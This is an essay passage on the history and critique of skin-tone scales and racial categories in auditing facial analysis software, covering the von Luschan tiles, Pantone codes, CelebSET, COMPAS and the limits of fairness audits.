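Suppose a paint company sells 36 colours identical to those of von Luschan's tiles. An auditor gives sample cards von Luschan's numbers and has people label photographs with them. The cards would match skin exactly as well as the tiles do. Raters would disagree just as often, confuse the same neighbouring colours and find nothing dark enough for the same people. An objection that applies to the tiles but not to the cards must therefore be about something other than accuracy.

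One difference is that volunteers who recognised von Luschan's scale might refuse to take part. If dark-skinned people refused more often than others, the auditor's sample would be skewed, and the scale's history would affect the results, though only because people knew about it. Paint cards might not avoid this problem entirely. According to Bowman, people resented the tiles because they felt compared with a white standard, and a row of cards running from light to dark could give the same impression.

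Pantone, the company whose colour codes printers use worldwide, is the nearest real case. Rossi describes *Humanæ*, a series of portraits by the Brazilian artist Angélica Dass. She photographs people against backgrounds that match their skin and captions each picture with a code, such as "Pantone 61-8 C". The critic Alejandro Castellote praised the codes for giving no colour more importance than another. Rossi is less comfortable with the idea that a technical system can take the politics out of skin colour. (Pantone itself started as a small printing firm that specialised in cards for matching cosmetics.)

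No code appears twice in the series. This suits a set of portraits, but an auditor who gave each person a different code would have no groups to compare. To test whether a system does worse on darker faces, the auditor would have to order the codes by lightness, which would recreate a light-to-dark scale.

### Numbers that look like a ranking

Srinivasan suggests that an idea's history can also matter because it can reveal what the idea does. Beatty and Hristova, for instance, trace the influence of von Luschan's numbers into current debates about race in forensics and security. Critics who take this approach object to the scales' effects today, arguing that sorting people from light to dark makes race look natural and repeats an old ranking with white people at the top.

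Kim, Rushmeier and colleagues (2021), in *Countering Racial Bias in Computer Graphics Research*, object to the numbers themselves. They point out that Fitzpatrick's scale gives white European skin the number one, and they write that von Luschan's puts it at zero. (The tiles actually start at 1.) They propose placing people on a quarter of a circle instead:

position = *a*i + *b*j, where *a*² + *b*² = 1

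If i stands for the lightest skin and j for the darkest, the two ends are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the point halfway between them is about (0.71, 0.71). Every point is the same distance from the centre, so no one has a larger value than anyone else, and no one is at zero. Kim and colleagues offer this notation to start a discussion, not as a finished solution. It changes how the positions are written but keeps their order, because the angle still runs from 0 degrees for the lightest skin to 90 for the darkest.

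Kim and colleagues think that numbering people in this way has visible effects. They found 19 graphics papers that showed only white people as evidence that a method could depict human skin. Some researchers had measured skin of types III and IV but showed only white skin in their finished images. These papers are good evidence of bias in the field, but they don't show that the numbering caused it. Kim and colleagues mention a simpler explanation for part of the bias, that researchers captured their own faces.

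A scale can order skin by lightness without ranking people by worth. Lasisi distinguishes classification, which sorts people, from valuation, which treats some as better, but argues that in practice the two work together. Fitzpatrick gives the palest skin the lowest number, while L* gives white the highest. A critic could describe either as putting white people at the top, which suggests that the ranking comes from how people read the numbers rather than from the numbers themselves.

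Two of the replacements for Fitzpatrick's types, Monk's ten tones and L*, also order people by lightness, so rejecting a scale for that reason alone would mean rejecting them too.

An auditor needs this order to detect some kinds of bias. Suppose a system fails on 2%, 4%, 6% and 8% of people in four groups, from lightest to darkest skin. Without the order, the auditor would see four different error rates but not that errors rise as skin gets darker.

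### Race as a fact of nature

Hanna and colleagues raise the deeper objection that research on fair algorithms treats race as a fixed attribute of a person, when laws, institutions and history have created racial categories and continue to change them. For example, US census interviewers decided each person's race until 1960, when people began reporting their own, so the same person's recorded race could change.

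They welcome the move from racial categories to visible features such as skin tone, and credit Buolamwini and her colleagues with it. But they warn that it is not a "full-stop solution", because researchers may still treat appearance as if it were race. Sorting people by their features also recalls physiognomy, the discredited practice of judging character from the face.

Audits can easily conflate race with skin tone, as the CelebSET dataset shows. Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020), in *Saving Face*, built it from pictures of 80 celebrities. The "darker" group contained people listed as Black on fan websites and classified as Fitzpatrick types III to VI. The "lighter" group contained people listed as white and classified as types I to III. Two celebrities of type III could therefore be in opposite groups because of their listed race. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that their ethnicity labels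 have inherent limitations.

In *Racial categories in machine learning*, Benthall and Haynes (2018) describe a dilemma for anyone designing a fair system. A system that ignores race may reproduce racial inequality, but one that uses racial categories, even to correct that inequality, reinforces categories that societies created to rank people.

The dispute over COMPAS, software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, shows that labels of uncertain origin can still reveal bias. Reporters at ProPublica found that the software more often wrongly rated Black defendants than white defendants as likely to reoffend, although race was not one of its inputs. They could make the comparison only because a Florida sheriff's office had recorded each defendant's race, but one of the reporters told Hanna and colleagues that he did not know how the office had decided what to record.

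Benthall and Haynes propose that designers use software to look for segregated groups in data on people's housing, social ties, appearance, class and ancestry, so that they can treat these groups equally without naming any race. Hanna and colleagues' main doubts are that people would probably interpret the new groups as races anyway, and that groups based on housing might be of little use for studying policing or employment. The proposal would also be hard to apply to an audit of web photographs, which seldom show where someone lives or whom they know.

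Auditors could more easily adopt another of Benthall and Haynes's suggestions, which is to record who assigned each racial label, when and in what circumstances. A skin-tone label could include the same information, for example "type IV, chosen by two of three online workers from a street photograph", so that readers don't mistake a judgement for a fact about the person.

Skin-tone labels can also reveal inequality that racial categories hide, as in Monk's finding about schooling. Benthall and Haynes cite evidence that schools and the criminal justice system treat lighter-skinned Black people more favourably than darker-skinned ones. An auditor who refused to record skin tone to avoid repeating an old ranking could not tell whether a vision system was adding to this inequality.

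Most of these critics do not want auditors to stop comparing groups. Hanna and colleagues accept that measuring race is important for finding out whether systems work differently for different people. They want researchers to explain why they chose their categories, who did the classifying and whom the results will serve.

### Passing an audit

An audit that finds a system fair can help a company sell it, even if nobody should use it. Raji and colleagues, who include both researchers behind Gender Shades, raised this concern when several US proposals recommended using the results of such audits to decide whether to approve facial analysis software. They argue that guessing people's gender is harmful even when the guesses are equally accurate for everyone, because it can reinforce stereotypes and excludes transgender and non-binary people. An audit that persuades companies to improve gender-guessing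 software may also make guessing gender seem acceptable.

Companies may also improve only what auditors test. In October 2019, Raji and colleagues tested three companies' programs on CelebSET. The table shows the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between the groups for which each program did best and worst.

| Company | Guessing gender | Guessing age |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.25 | 29.47 |
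| Amazon | 0.50 | 29.10 |
| Clarifai | 19.10 | 11.21 |

Earlier audits had publicly tested Microsoft and Amazon, but not Clarifai, on gender. The pattern suggests that those audits led to improvements on gender that did not extend to age. Other explanations are possible, since age is harder to guess and the darker women in CelebSET were on average five years older than the lighter women. The sample of eighty celebrities is also small.

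Raji and colleagues conclude that auditors should aim to "expose blind spots rather than validate performance". A bad result can be a reason to delay or stop using a system, but a good result is not enough to justify using it.

A more accurate skin-tone scale would not answer this objection and could make the problem worse. Suppose perfectly accurate labels showed that a police camera system recognised dark- and light-skinned people equally well. The police could cite this result in support of the system, although people they already stop too often might then face more effective surveillance. This harm would be a reason to oppose the system, but on Messick's account it would not make the scale invalid, because it would come from an accurate measurement.

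Sometimes the case against a system is clear without an audit by skin tone. Hanna and colleagues cite a study of predictive policing software, which uses police records to forecast crime. In nine of the 13 US jurisdictions studied, the software used data from periods when the police were under investigation for corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal practices.

Auditing can also make later checks harder. After audits of their products, IBM removed face recognition from its public programming interface, and Kairos put its services behind an expensive paywall. Raji and colleagues welcome the fact that this stopped some developers from using flawed products, but they warn that business customers may still be using such systems, which outside auditors now find harder to test.
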